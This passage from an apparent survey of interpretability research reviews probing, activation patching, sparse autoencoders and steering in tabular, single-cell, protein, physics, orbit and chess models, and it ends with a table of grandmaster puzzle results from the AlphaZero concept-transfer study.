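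Keeping the columns separate helped a lot when only one of 20 was relevant. In that case, the network with a token per row had an excess error 0.63 higher than the network with a token per cell, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. The gap almost disappeared when all 20 columns mattered. Interventions on the released TabPFN v2 suggested that it also sends information along separate pathways for separate columns, depending on the task.

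Attention weights give a rougher picture of the same process. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) tracks them through TabPFN's layers on a table with two informative columns and many random ones. Attention focused on the label at layer 3, spread across the columns in the middle layers and concentrated on the two informative ones by layer 12. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering* (2026) finds that, in synthetic data with known causes, TabPFN v2's attention between columns reflects which variables affect which. No single attention head shows this clearly, so the paper's probe has to combine all six heads.

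A borrower who earns 20% more than a new applicant is still a useful comparison if default risk changes slowly with income, but may be little help in predicting the applicant's risk if it changes quickly. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied this through frequency, a measure of how quickly the target varies as the input changes.

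In one experiment, seven networks, including four released tabular foundation models, received sets of points from sine waves of different frequencies. For each network, a single linear probe predicted the frequency of all the waves from the network's activations, averaged over the points whose values the network had to predict. The probe's R² was at least 0.95 in every network and 0.993 in TabPFN-2.5.

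To find out whether the networks use this information, the researchers patched activations from wave B into a run on wave A. They measured the causal effect as

$$\mathrm{CE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(\hat{y}_{\text{patched}},\,\hat{y}_B)}{\mathrm{MSE}(\hat{y}_A,\,\hat{y}_B)}$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. The score is 0 if patching leaves the predictions for A unchanged and 1 if it turns them into the predictions for B. In DVA-PFN, a small network that the researchers trained on smooth curves, replacing all the activations after the first layer gave a score of 0.999.

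Replacing everything would also transfer any other differences between the waves, so a more informative test replaced only the directions that correlated best with frequency. The researchers ran this test on a small network trained on decision trees, whose outputs change in steps and contain no waves. Replacing 16 of the network's 192 directions gave a causal effect of 0.68, compared with 0.06 for 16 random directions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that any network making such predictions has to estimate how quickly the target changes, because this determines how far it can generalise from each labelled point.

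A control with random weights shows how easily a probe can mislead. In an untrained DVA-PFN, the linear probe's R² for frequency fell to 0.18, but a stronger probe, itself a small neural network, still scored at least 0.99. The untrained network preserved the frequency in a nonlinear form, which the stronger probe learned to decode. A high score from that probe is therefore not evidence that the network learned to represent frequency during training. The linear probe did distinguish the trained network from the untrained one, as it did for the network trained on decision trees, where its R² was 0.95 after training and 0.09 before.

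Sharma and colleagues also extracted the structure from DVA-PFN by training a decoder to turn the network's activations into a kernel, an explicit formula for how similarity falls with distance. Predictions from this formula were competitive with two standard methods and took about one two-hundredth of the computing time, but they were less accurate than the network's own predictions.

The researchers still chose frequency in advance as the quantity to study, and real tables seldom come with a known frequency to check against. On eight pairs of real datasets, they could only locate the directions through which the labelled rows affect TabPFN's predictions. In seven of the eight pairs, replacing 64 of the 192 directions had at least 85% of the effect of replacing all of them. Nobody has established what those 64 directions represent.

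### Parts whose role changes with the table

The networks encode frequency in the same way across sets of points, but their encoding of other quantities may vary. Gupta and colleagues gave TabPFN v2 many tables that followed *z* = α*x* + β*y*, each with its own α and β, and trained a probe to read the coefficients. The probe did poorly on activations from separate tables. It succeeded after the researchers merged the tables into one and added a column that marked which coefficients applied, but they suspect that it mostly recognised which group a row belonged to.

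The results were clearer within a single table. For the formula *z* = *ab* + *c*, a linear probe could read the product *ab* best in the middle layers and less well in later layers, as *z* emerged. This is consistent with TabPFN multiplying first and then adding, but without patching it does not prove that TabPFN uses the product.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* reports a similar instability in TabPFN-2.5. The attention head whose removal did the most damage was in layer 0 for one task and layer 16 for another. The researchers also tried to steer predictions by adding a fixed direction to the activations, which often works in language models, but a direction computed from one set of rows had almost no effect on other rows. The attention head results come from two synthetic datasets and the steering result from only one, so they may not hold generally.

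If they do hold, they make features harder to name. A direction in TabPFN might need a new name for every table, whereas a researcher who identifies a direction for "blue" in a language model expects it to mean the same thing in the next text.

### The search for medical concepts

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for neurons in TabPFN that respond to a single medical concept. It used emergency department records to predict four outcomes: death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, a critical outcome and admission to hospital. The concepts were diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases, ranging from broad categories to specific conditions.

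For each code, they ranked all 2,304 neurons by how much information each neuron's activity gave about it. If only a small share *p* of neurons did at least as well as neuron *i* on code *j*, that neuron had a high "surprisal" for the code, *s* = −log *p*. Selectivity is one code's share of the neuron's surprisal over all the codes:

$$\text{selectivity}_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_c s_{ic}}$$

A neuron that stood out for one diagnosis and no other would score 1.

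Most neurons did not stand out for any particular code. For each task, Knauer and Rodner picked the neuron and code with the best combination of the two scores, and the result was statistically significant in two of the four tasks. The neuron matched to congenital malformations in the intensive care task had the highest selectivity, 0.73. Its activity was most closely related to past intensive care admissions, heart rate and an underactive thyroid, which together do not obviously indicate a congenital malformation.

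In the admission task, the best neuron scored 0.62 for transport accidents. Knauer and Rodner suggest that it may combine an urgent triage rating with low oxygen as signs of a chest injury. This is plausible, but they did not change the neuron's activity to see how the predictions changed. They acknowledge that their significance test relies on simplifying assumptions and that no neuron responded almost exclusively to one concept.

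Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, repeated the search on a newer version of TabPFN with a better test. They shuffled the codes among patients many times to see how strong an association could arise by chance. Fewer than 1% of neurons passed. The best of these matched codes such as depression, heart failure and cancer, but not congenital malformations or transport accidents. The two searches are not directly comparable because both the network and the scoring method changed. Even so, there is little reason to treat either list as a set of concepts that TabPFN normally uses.

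A shuffling test can show that a neuron's activity is related to a diagnosis, but an untrained network might pass it too, because its inputs already contain information about the patient's illness. Heap and colleagues' comparison with random networks would be as useful here as it is for language models.

The weak results are roughly what one should expect from TabPFN's training. The same weights have to handle data about patients, borrowers and wines, so a neuron permanently dedicated to heart failure would be of little use. People have words for what the network does, such as votes, averages, relevance and frequency, but these come from statistics, not medicine. A network trained only on hospital records would be a fairer place to look for medical concepts.

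For networks trained on a single table, *XNNTab* (2025) uses the column names as a vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder finds the features, and a separate procedure then learns a rule for each feature that describes the training rows where it is most active. In a table of loans, a rule might be "income below 30,000 and at least two missed payments". The final prediction is a weighted sum of the features. Anyone who understands the columns can read the rules, but a rule may not describe the rows where its feature is only weakly active and still contributes to the prediction.

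### A direct comparison of images and tables

If interpretability depends on the kind of data, the same methods should give different results on images and tables. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, using networks that compress each input into ten numbers and then reconstruct it. They trained five versions of the network on each of four tables and on dSprites, a set of simple artificial images of shapes. They used three random starts for each combination, for a total of 75 networks.

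To measure causal effect, they varied one of the ten numbers over its usual range and recorded the average change in the reconstruction. The gap between images and tables was largest in the β-VAE, a version with a stronger penalty on the information that the ten numbers carry. Its causal effect averaged 0.133 on images and 0.043 on tables.

They also measured modularity, the degree to which each of the ten numbers responds to a single group of input variables, such as demographics or payment history. Modularity averaged 0.092 on tables and 0.125 on images, so it was only 26% lower on tables, not about 50% lower as stated in the abstract. The standard version was about half as modular on tables as on images, but the β-VAE was more modular on tables.

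Network type does not seem to explain these gaps, because all 75 networks were fully connected, meaning every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. The image networks did have wider layers. Using one network type makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the image networks lacked the convolutional design behind the best-known interpretability results on images.

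Reconstruction quality explains much more, with a correlation of −0.886 between causal effect and reconstruction error across all the networks. The β-VAE's error was 2 to 2.7 times that of the standard version on tables, but 6% higher on images. In the worst case, a table of incomes, the β-VAE's average causal effect was 0.0003, so the network had practically stopped using the ten numbers. DIP-VAE-II, a version that reconstructed most of the tables well, had almost the same causal effect on tables (0.167) as on images (0.168).

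Roy and colleagues argue that the penalty does its damage by making reconstruction worse, so poor reconstruction is not a rival explanation. They may be right, but then their result is about a penalty that suits tables badly, and they tested it at only one strength. The result gives no reason to think that a network that works well on tables must be harder to interpret.

The measurements raise some doubts. A change of 0.1 in a pixel whose value is 0 or 1 is not comparable to a change of 0.1 in a rescaled column of incomes. The errors reported for images, between 0.245 and 0.271, are also strangely high. Guessing 0.5 for every black or white pixel would give an error of 0.25, so unless these figures are on a different scale, the image networks had learned very little.

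The difference in modularity may have more to do with dSprites than with images in general. Shape, size and position vary independently in dSprites by design, whereas age, education and occupation tend to be correlated in real people. Roy and colleagues give this as the likely cause. Objects in photographs also tend to occur together, so networks trained on photographs might be closer in modularity to those trained on tables. The measure is also weak, because sorting the input variables into random groups gave an average modularity of 0.080, compared with 0.099 for meaningful groups.

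### What the algorithm tells a user about one prediction

If TabPFNv2 predicts that a loan applicant will default, a lender could use the vote rule to list the past borrowers with the most weight and see how their loans turned out. The lender could also check whether those borrowers were comparable to the applicant and whether any of their records were wrong. But the vote only approximates the network, and their predictions will sometimes differ. In those cases, the list would support a different decision from the one the applicant received.

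In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) avoid this mismatch by building the rule into the network. Their system, KernelICL, replaces the last stage of TabICL with an explicit weighted average of the training labels, so the listed weights are exactly the ones that produce the prediction. In its simplest form, a fixed number of the nearest rows get equal weight and the rest get none. For the other forms, the researchers estimate how many rows contribute to a prediction, so a user can tell whether it depends on a few rows they could inspect or on slight influences from hundreds. On 55 datasets, KernelICL performed about as well as existing tabular foundation models.

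KernelICL still uses a deep network to compute distances, so the lender cannot see why two borrowers count as similar. The lender can investigate by changing the inputs and rerunning the model, but this works on any model and requires no knowledge of the algorithm.

We can see from the algorithm, but not from the application form alone, that the prediction depends on the other borrowers in the table as well as on the applicant. If the lender adds last month's cases or corrects an old record, the same application may get a different answer, even though the network's weights have not changed.

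## What it has found in models of cells, proteins and physical systems

Biologists have spent decades cataloguing which genes work together and what the parts of a protein do, and physicists can measure or simulate the quantities behind their data. Researchers who study scientific foundation models (networks pretrained on large scientific datasets) describe features using these catalogues and quantities instead of everyday words, and use a statistical test to check whether each feature matches a catalogue entry or quantity.

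### How a feature gets its name from a database

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, named features this way in Geneformer and scGPT, two models each trained on at least 30 million cells. Each input is one cell, written as a list of its active genes. Geneformer receives only their order, while scGPT also receives a measure of how active each gene is. Both models compute separate activations for each gene, so a feature can be strong at one gene and absent at the next.

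One feature in Geneformer's first layer was strongest at the genes MKI67, CENPF, TOP2A, CDK1 and AURKB. A cell biologist would recognise these as genes for cell division, but could not check tens of thousands of features by hand. A program therefore averages each feature's strength at every gene and keeps the 20 genes with the highest averages. It compares them with the gene sets in five databases, which record, for example, the genes involved in a process or the proteins that interact. For each set, Fisher's exact test gives the probability that 20 random genes would overlap with it at least as much.

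Suppose there are 10,000 genes, and a database lists 200 of them under cell division. A random choice of 20 would include 0.4 of these on average. If the feature's top 20 include six, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is

$$P(X \ge 6) = \sum_{x=6}^{20} \frac{\binom{200}{x}\binom{9800}{20-x}}{\binom{10000}{20}} \approx 0.0000018$$

or about 1 in 550,000.

The program must also allow for the number of tests. With 5,000 gene sets and the usual 5% threshold, a meaningless feature could get up to 250 matches by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction ranks the *m* probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05*k*/*m*, where *k* is its rank, and accepts every match up to that point. If cell division were the only match among the 5,000 sets, its probability would have to be at most 1 in 100,000. Its probability is well below that, so the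 feature counts as annotated.

A feature counts towards the annotation rate if it has even one such match, but most have several. Geneformer's annotated features average nearly eight matches each, partly because the databases contain overlapping entries. A feature's short label, such as "mitosis", is therefore one choice among several, and it describes only the feature's top 20 genes.

### An atlas of two cell models

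Kendiukhov trained a sparse autoencoder on each of Geneformer's 18 layers and scGPT's 12. The Geneformer autoencoders had 82,525 active features, of which 52.4% matched at least one database entry. The scGPT autoencoders had 24,527, of which 31.0% matched. These rates are a poor measure of which model encodes more biology, because the autoencoders had dictionaries of different sizes and were trained on different cells.

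In Geneformer, the annotation rate fell from 58.6% in the first layer to 45.4% halfway through, then recovered to about 56% before falling again. Early features tended to match molecular processes such as DNA repair, while later ones tended to match broader programmes such as cell differentiation. Kendiukhov suggests that the middle layers perform more abstract computations, which are harder to match to a single entry. That is plausible, but noisier features in those layers could also explain the low rate.

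Kendiukhov also writes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a compression of more than 70 to one. But 82,525 is the total number of features across 18 layers, each with its own 1,152 dimensions. Within one layer the ratio is four to one, which Kendiukhov set in advance by choosing the dictionary size.

To test whether features affect the output, Kendiukhov took 50 richly annotated features from one of Geneformer's later layers and set them to zero one at a time. The measure of specificity compares the average change in output at the genes in a feature's annotation with the average change at all other genes:

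$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\bar{\Delta}_{\text{annotated genes}}|}{|\bar{\Delta}_{\text{other genes}}|}$$

The median was 2.36. Thirty of the 50 features scored above 2, and six scored above 10.

Some specificity is expected because a feature is annotated from the genes where it is strongest, and deleting it removes the most at those genes. The ratio can also be very large when changes at the other genes cancel out. The top feature scored 114.5 because deleting it changed the output by −0.208 at its own genes and by an average of only 0.002 elsewhere. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, which means no specificity. But Kendiukhov had not kept the original activity levels and had to give every gene the same value, so this result is weak evidence for or against specificity.

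A harder test used transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If Geneformer had learned which factor controls which genes, silencing a factor should change the features that represent its targets. Kendiukhov used data from an experiment in which biologists silenced genes one at a time in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. The test covered 100 silenced genes, with 20 cells for each. Of these genes, 48 were transcription factors with known targets in the TRRUST database.

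Silencing changed at least one of Geneformer's features for 92 of the 100 genes, with an average of 2.5 features per gene. But the features that changed matched the transcription factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48 factors (6%), well below Kendiukhov's 30% criterion for success.

The autoencoder might have failed because it had learned from only one kind of cell. Kendiukhov therefore trained another on an equal mix of data from K562 cells and from immune, kidney and lung cells. The count rose to 5 of 48, but none of the five had been among the original three, so the increase looks more like chance than improvement.

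Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together, but very little about which genes control which. The conclusion fits the data, but the test could have missed some regulatory knowledge, because TRRUST lists only a fraction of the real regulatory links and a handful of responding features, each summarised by 20 genes, is a coarse way to look for them. Training the autoencoder on more kinds of cell does not solve either problem.

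### Features that match nothing

Nearly half of Geneformer's features and more than two-thirds of scGPT's have no match in any of the databases. To find out whether Geneformer's were noise, Kendiukhov measured how often pairs of features were active at the same gene in the same cell:

$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

The score is 0 if two features are active together as often as expected by chance, and 3 if they are active together eight times as often as that. An algorithm then sorted each layer's features into modules whose members are often active together. In the four layers examined, between 95% and 98.5% of unannotated features shared a module with annotated ones.

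This is weak evidence that the unannotated features have a biological meaning too, because almost any feature would pass the test. Each layer has only 6 to 12 modules, which together contain at least 96% of its features. In layer 11, 98.5% of the unannotated features shared a module with annotated ones, but 99.3% of all features belonged to some module, so the unannotated ones did slightly worse than average. Kendiukhov acknowledges this problem and adds that features may be active together for purely statistical reasons. In a stricter test, which grouped the unannotated features by their top genes, only 2–3% formed clusters.

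Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* that databases may also be too narrow. They studied scGPT and a smaller model, scVI, and asked an immunologist to interpret features alongside the automatic matching.

They first had to show the expert which genes drive a feature. They took a cell where the feature was strong and found the most similar cells where it was absent. They then copied the activity of one gene at a time from one of those cells into the first cell. The more the feature weakened, the more that gene mattered. This is better than listing the genes that are active when the feature is, since many of those have no influence on it.

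The immunologist judged 20 features and 20 single neurons from each model without knowing which were which. The features were easier to interpret, and some received labels such as "cytotoxic lymphocyte". Even so, nearly half of the features had no clear interpretation from either the expert or the database. Claye and colleagues suggest that current biological knowledge may be too limited to explain some of them. But the expert relied on reference sources that the study's software did not yet include, so some of these features may already have names that the study missed. The sample was also small, with one expert and 40 features.

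### Proteins, antibodies and DNA

Protein labels can be more precise than gene sets because they can apply to single positions in a sequence. In InterPLM, a study of protein language models, Simon and Zou set a threshold on each feature's strength to turn it into a yes-or-no prediction, then compared the predictions with known labels. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to models that generate antibody sequences.

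Their measure was the F₁ score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" predictions that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A feature had to score at least 0.2 higher than always predicting "yes" would. If 10% of antibodies have a property, always predicting "yes" scores 0.18, so a feature has to score more than 0.38.

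One property the researchers studied was the J gene, a DNA segment that helps form part of the antibody. The heavy chain has six versions, IGHJ1 to IGHJ6. In p-IgGen, an antibody model with 17 million parameters, a probe combining many features identified the version with an average F₁ of 0.93. Single features did less well. In two other antibody models, the best features for four of the versions scored between 0.54 and 0.78, and the researchers found no strong features for the remaining two versions.

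Haque and colleagues tried to steer p-IgGen by amplifying features that matched the gene IGHJ4, but this did not reliably produce more antibodies with that gene. A feature's good score therefore did not mean that the model used it to generate new antibodies. Some of the matching features only marked positions that hardly vary between antibodies.

They had more success with an ordered autoencoder, whose training forces the first features in the dictionary to reconstruct as much as possible on their own. Steering with one of its features raised the share of IGHJ4 in 1,000 generated sequences, with a correlation of 0.94 between steering strength and the share. Steering with another lowered it, with a correlation of −0.98. Steering with an ordered feature also worked in the other two antibody models. But the ordered features in p-IgGen were active across much of the sequence rather than at the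 J region, so the features that gave control were harder to interpret than those that didn't.

Antibodies also lack the large labelled datasets that exist for proteins in general, so Haque and colleagues could not name features automatically at scale and instead tested a few concepts they chose themselves. *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by other researchers who looked beyond labelled sites and found that the internal representations of Evo 2, a model of DNA, reflect the evolutionary relationships between species.

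### Measured quantities in physics

Physicists can compare features with measurements instead of catalogues. IceCube is a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice whose light sensors record the flashes from neutrino collisions. A network called PolarBERT estimates each neutrino's direction from the pattern of light. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on the 256 numbers that PolarBERT uses to summarise each event.

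Their standard for naming a feature was stricter than a database match. The feature had to separate events with some property from events without it, and do so again on new data. It also had to separate them when the two groups had similar light-pulse counts, total light and true directions, which excludes features that only track something correlated with the property. Only a few of the 1,024 features passed. The best responded to bright events with few unreliable pulses. Its AUC was 0.91, falling to 0.79 in the hardest matched comparison.

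PolarBERT barely uses this feature to estimate direction. Deleting it increased the average error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated features. Deleting another feature added 15 degrees to the error for bright, clean events. This second feature loosely followed brightness but failed the tests it had to pass to be given a name.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then calculated which direction in the activations the estimate was most sensitive to. A single direction accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity across the dataset, and it matched no physical quantity they tested. But a minority of very sensitive events dominated that total. For the typical event, the direction accounted for none of the sensitivity, so not every estimate depends on it.

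The named features were useful for a different task, predicting how wrong PolarBERT's estimate would be. The researchers trained a small network to do this from the same activations. Deleting the feature for bright, clean events now raised the predicted error by roughly a third. The median error was 3.2 degrees for the 20% of events with the lowest predicted error, compared with 20.2 degrees for the 20% with the most light. A simple linear model did equally well without the autoencoder, so the named features help explain this result but were not needed to achieve it.

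Results for Walrus, a model of fluids and similar systems with 1.3 billion parameters, were less clear. In Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), *Sparse probes and murky physics*, the test case was shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and curl into vortices. An autoencoder on one middle layer produced 22,528 features. To decide which to look at, the researchers ranked them by their correlation with enstrophy, a measure of the total amount of swirling:

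$$\mathcal{E} = \int |\omega|^2\,dx$$

where ω is the local rate of spin.

The top feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over the course of a simulation. When the researchers shuffled the enstrophy values, 99% of the correlations were below 0.30. With the real values, between 6% and 10% of all features, well over a thousand, exceeded 0.30. Shuffling is probably too lenient a control, because enstrophy changes smoothly over time and any feature that steadily rises or falls will correlate with it.

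Maps of where the features were active were no more conclusive. At an early time step, some features were active in the same regions in two simulations, but this similarity soon disappeared. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not consistently match the features to familiar physical quantities. They leave open whether Walrus represents the flow in an unfamiliar way or their method introduced the confusion.

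*Physics Steering* by Fear and colleagues (2025), an earlier study of Walrus, used steering vectors. Steering can test whether Walrus uses a direction, which a correlation with enstrophy cannot do.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A network may predict a physical system well without having learned the law behind it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It accurately predicted where planets would go next, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which says that the force between two bodies is

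$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues did not search for a gravity feature. They reasoned that a network reveals what it has learned by how it generalises from a little new data. The idea is easiest to see in the board game Othello, which they also studied. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers give each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a few labelled examples, and see how it labels other sequences. If it thinks in terms of boards, two sequences that end in the same position should get the same label. Over many random labellings, the score is

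$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

where φ(*x*) is the board after sequence *x* and *m̂*(*x*) is the network's label. A network that always answered 0 would get full marks, so a second score measures whether it also tells different boards apart. The Othello networks tended to group boards by which moves were legal next, rather than by the full position.

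For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet. A network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law should learn this easily, but its predictions were poor. The formula that best described the predicted forces made no physical sense and changed with the sample of data. They conclude that the network had learned a collection of shortcuts.

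Part of the reason is how the network received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the released model in *From Kepler to Newton*. The model's designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random starting embedding, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. It only partly succeeded. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly cannot accurately calculate the distances it needs to compute gravity.

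In smaller experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx A\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

where *D* is the amount of training data, *V* is the number of intervals and *A* is a constant. Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues then gave the network continuous coordinates, added noise to its training inputs to make it more robust to its own small errors, and limited how much of the past trajectory it could use. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler had done. With a short history, it learned to represent forces, as in Newton's account, where the next position depends only on the last two. The researchers had not built in the law of gravity. The original failure therefore came from how the network was set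 up and trained, not from a limit of transformers in general.

### Why a search fails

A search can fail because people have no name for what the network uses, because the method missed the feature, or because the network never learned the mechanism. Each cause needs a different remedy, and researchers can often tell which one applies.

The sensitive direction in PolarBERT is the best candidate for something without a name. It stayed nearly the same when the researchers recalculated it on new data, and changing the activations along such directions changed the estimate. The unannotated features in Geneformer have not passed a comparable test. But it is hard to prove that no name exists. The PolarBERT team compared the direction with a short list of quantities, and another physicist might still recognise it.

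The method also missed features in PolarBERT. No feature in the final layer matched the depth of an event in the ice, but an autoencoder on the second layer found one with an AUC of 0.986. No single feature captured whether an event was long or compact, though linear probes partly recovered this from the activations, with an R² between 0.46 and 0.65. Researchers can use a probe to expose this kind of failure when they have labels to train it on. The autoencoders may have missed features in Geneformer too, since they left 15–23% of the variation in its activations unexplained.

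Better interpretability tools won't help if the network never learned the mechanism. *From Observation to Insight* argues that this is the real bottleneck, because training for prediction alone does not specifically encourage a network to organise its knowledge around mechanisms. The orbit study is good evidence for this view, since its test does not depend on finding the right feature. For cell models, the best support comes from benchmarks, cited by both *From Observation to Insight* and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, in which the models did not reliably beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of altering a gene. A model that had learned which genes control which should have an advantage at this task.

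A lack of human concepts can explain only some of these failures. Gravity and gene regulation are textbook concepts, and researchers knew what they were looking for.

### Is biology a better test bed than language?

Some researchers see an advantage in working with scientific data because they can test whether a feature has been named correctly. If a feature in a cell model seems to stand for the targets of a transcription factor, a biologist can silence the factor and check, whereas people can only argue about whether a feature in a language model stands for irony. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues make the same case for particle physics, where researchers can use detector readings and simulations to test a proposed name numerically.

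The Geneformer atlas supports this view. The model's annotation rate suggested that it had learned a lot about biology. Only the silencing experiments, which are more demanding than most tests available for language models, showed how little it had learned about regulation.

Complete maps of which genes regulate which are generally unavailable for real cells, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated cells with 128 genes and a known regulatory network. They trained a model based on scGPT to predict the effect of altering each gene, then used a post hoc method to trace each prediction back to the inputs. One version of this method identified direct regulatory links somewhat better than chance, but it did not identify whether a gene raised or lowered the activity of its targets.

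The researchers also simulated a more realistic case where only the regulatory links to the six genes that respond most to each alteration are known. The model's scores recovered these links better than they recovered randomly chosen targets, and better than when the researchers shuffled which gene had been altered. Both controls are sensible, but on their own they might have led a researcher to conclude that the model had learned gene regulation.

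In a third control, the researchers rewired the network at random but kept the number of links into and out of every gene. This time, the scores fitted the true network no better than they fitted the rewired ones. The scores identified the genes that respond most to each alteration, but not which of those genes the altered gene regulates directly. This control is much harder to apply to real cells, because researchers can only rewire the links that biologists have already found.

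## Extracting concepts that people do not yet have

When a network uses a concept that nobody has named, people can try to learn it from the network. Chess is a good test case because a player who learns a new idea from a stronger program should find better moves.

### The overlap between people and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts nevertheless emerged in its network during training. The match with human concepts may be weaker in the deeper layers of such networks. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess network, a transformer of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded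 concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. The drop shows that human concepts become harder to read there, but it doesn't show what replaces them.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) use *M* for what a machine represents and *H* for what people know. They argue that most interpretability research stays within the overlap, and they looked for *M* − *H*, the part that only the machine has. The best-known example they give is move 37 in the second game of the Go match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators.

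To check whether AlphaZero has chess concepts that people lack (*M* − *H*), researchers ran positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games through its network and counted how many independent directions each set of activations spanned. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The boards were about equally varied (728 against 730), so the difference arose inside the network. This is only a rough sign, because an extra direction may not correspond to a chess concept.

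### Finding a concept vector

AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network with a tree search, which explores possible continuations and estimates how good each one is. The search produces a best line of play and many worse ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that if the best line follows a plan, some concept should be more strongly present along it than along a worse line. They represent the concept as a vector *v* and solve

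$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \;\text{ for all } t \le T$$

where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations *t* moves into the better and the worse line. As in a sparse autoencoder, minimising the sum of absolute values drives most entries to zero. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so it has no false minima to trap the solver. Taken literally, a vector of zeros would solve it, so a working version has to require some margin between the two sides.

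Suppose a layer has two numbers. The best line gives activations (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and a worse line gives (1, 1) and then (2, 5). Subtracting the worse line from the best gives (2, 0) and (2, −3). With a required margin of 1, the smallest solution is *v* = (0.5, 0), which gives the second number no weight. Layer 19 of AlphaZero has 16,384 numbers, so many vectors could fit one pair of lines by chance. The researchers added worse lines that branch off at later moves, each of which rules out more vectors.

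To choose the positions, they compared two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the other, and kept positions where the two disagreed about the best move. Any concept found in these positions is likely to be one that AlphaZero learned late in training.

### Filters for teachability and novelty

Many of the resulting vectors fitted only one position or repeated something players already knew. Schut and colleagues kept only those that could be taught to another network. For each vector, they collected more positions that satisfied its inequalities and called these positions prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to copy the final version's moves on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage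 removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

For the concepts shown, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes took the student as far as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the students trained on prototypes also improved more when tested on random positions, which would be surprising if the prototypes taught one specific idea. The prototypes may instead be unusually instructive positions in general.

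The novelty filter tests whether a vector is easier to build from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. The researchers extracted *k* basic directions from each set of activations, *u*ᵃ for AlphaZero and *u*ʰ for humans, and computed

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

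The score is positive if the human directions leave a larger error. Requiring a positive score for every *k* tested removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters. However, the novelty score depends on grandmasters' games, and a grandmaster may know an idea well but seldom get the chance to play it.

### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then attempted new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

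| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

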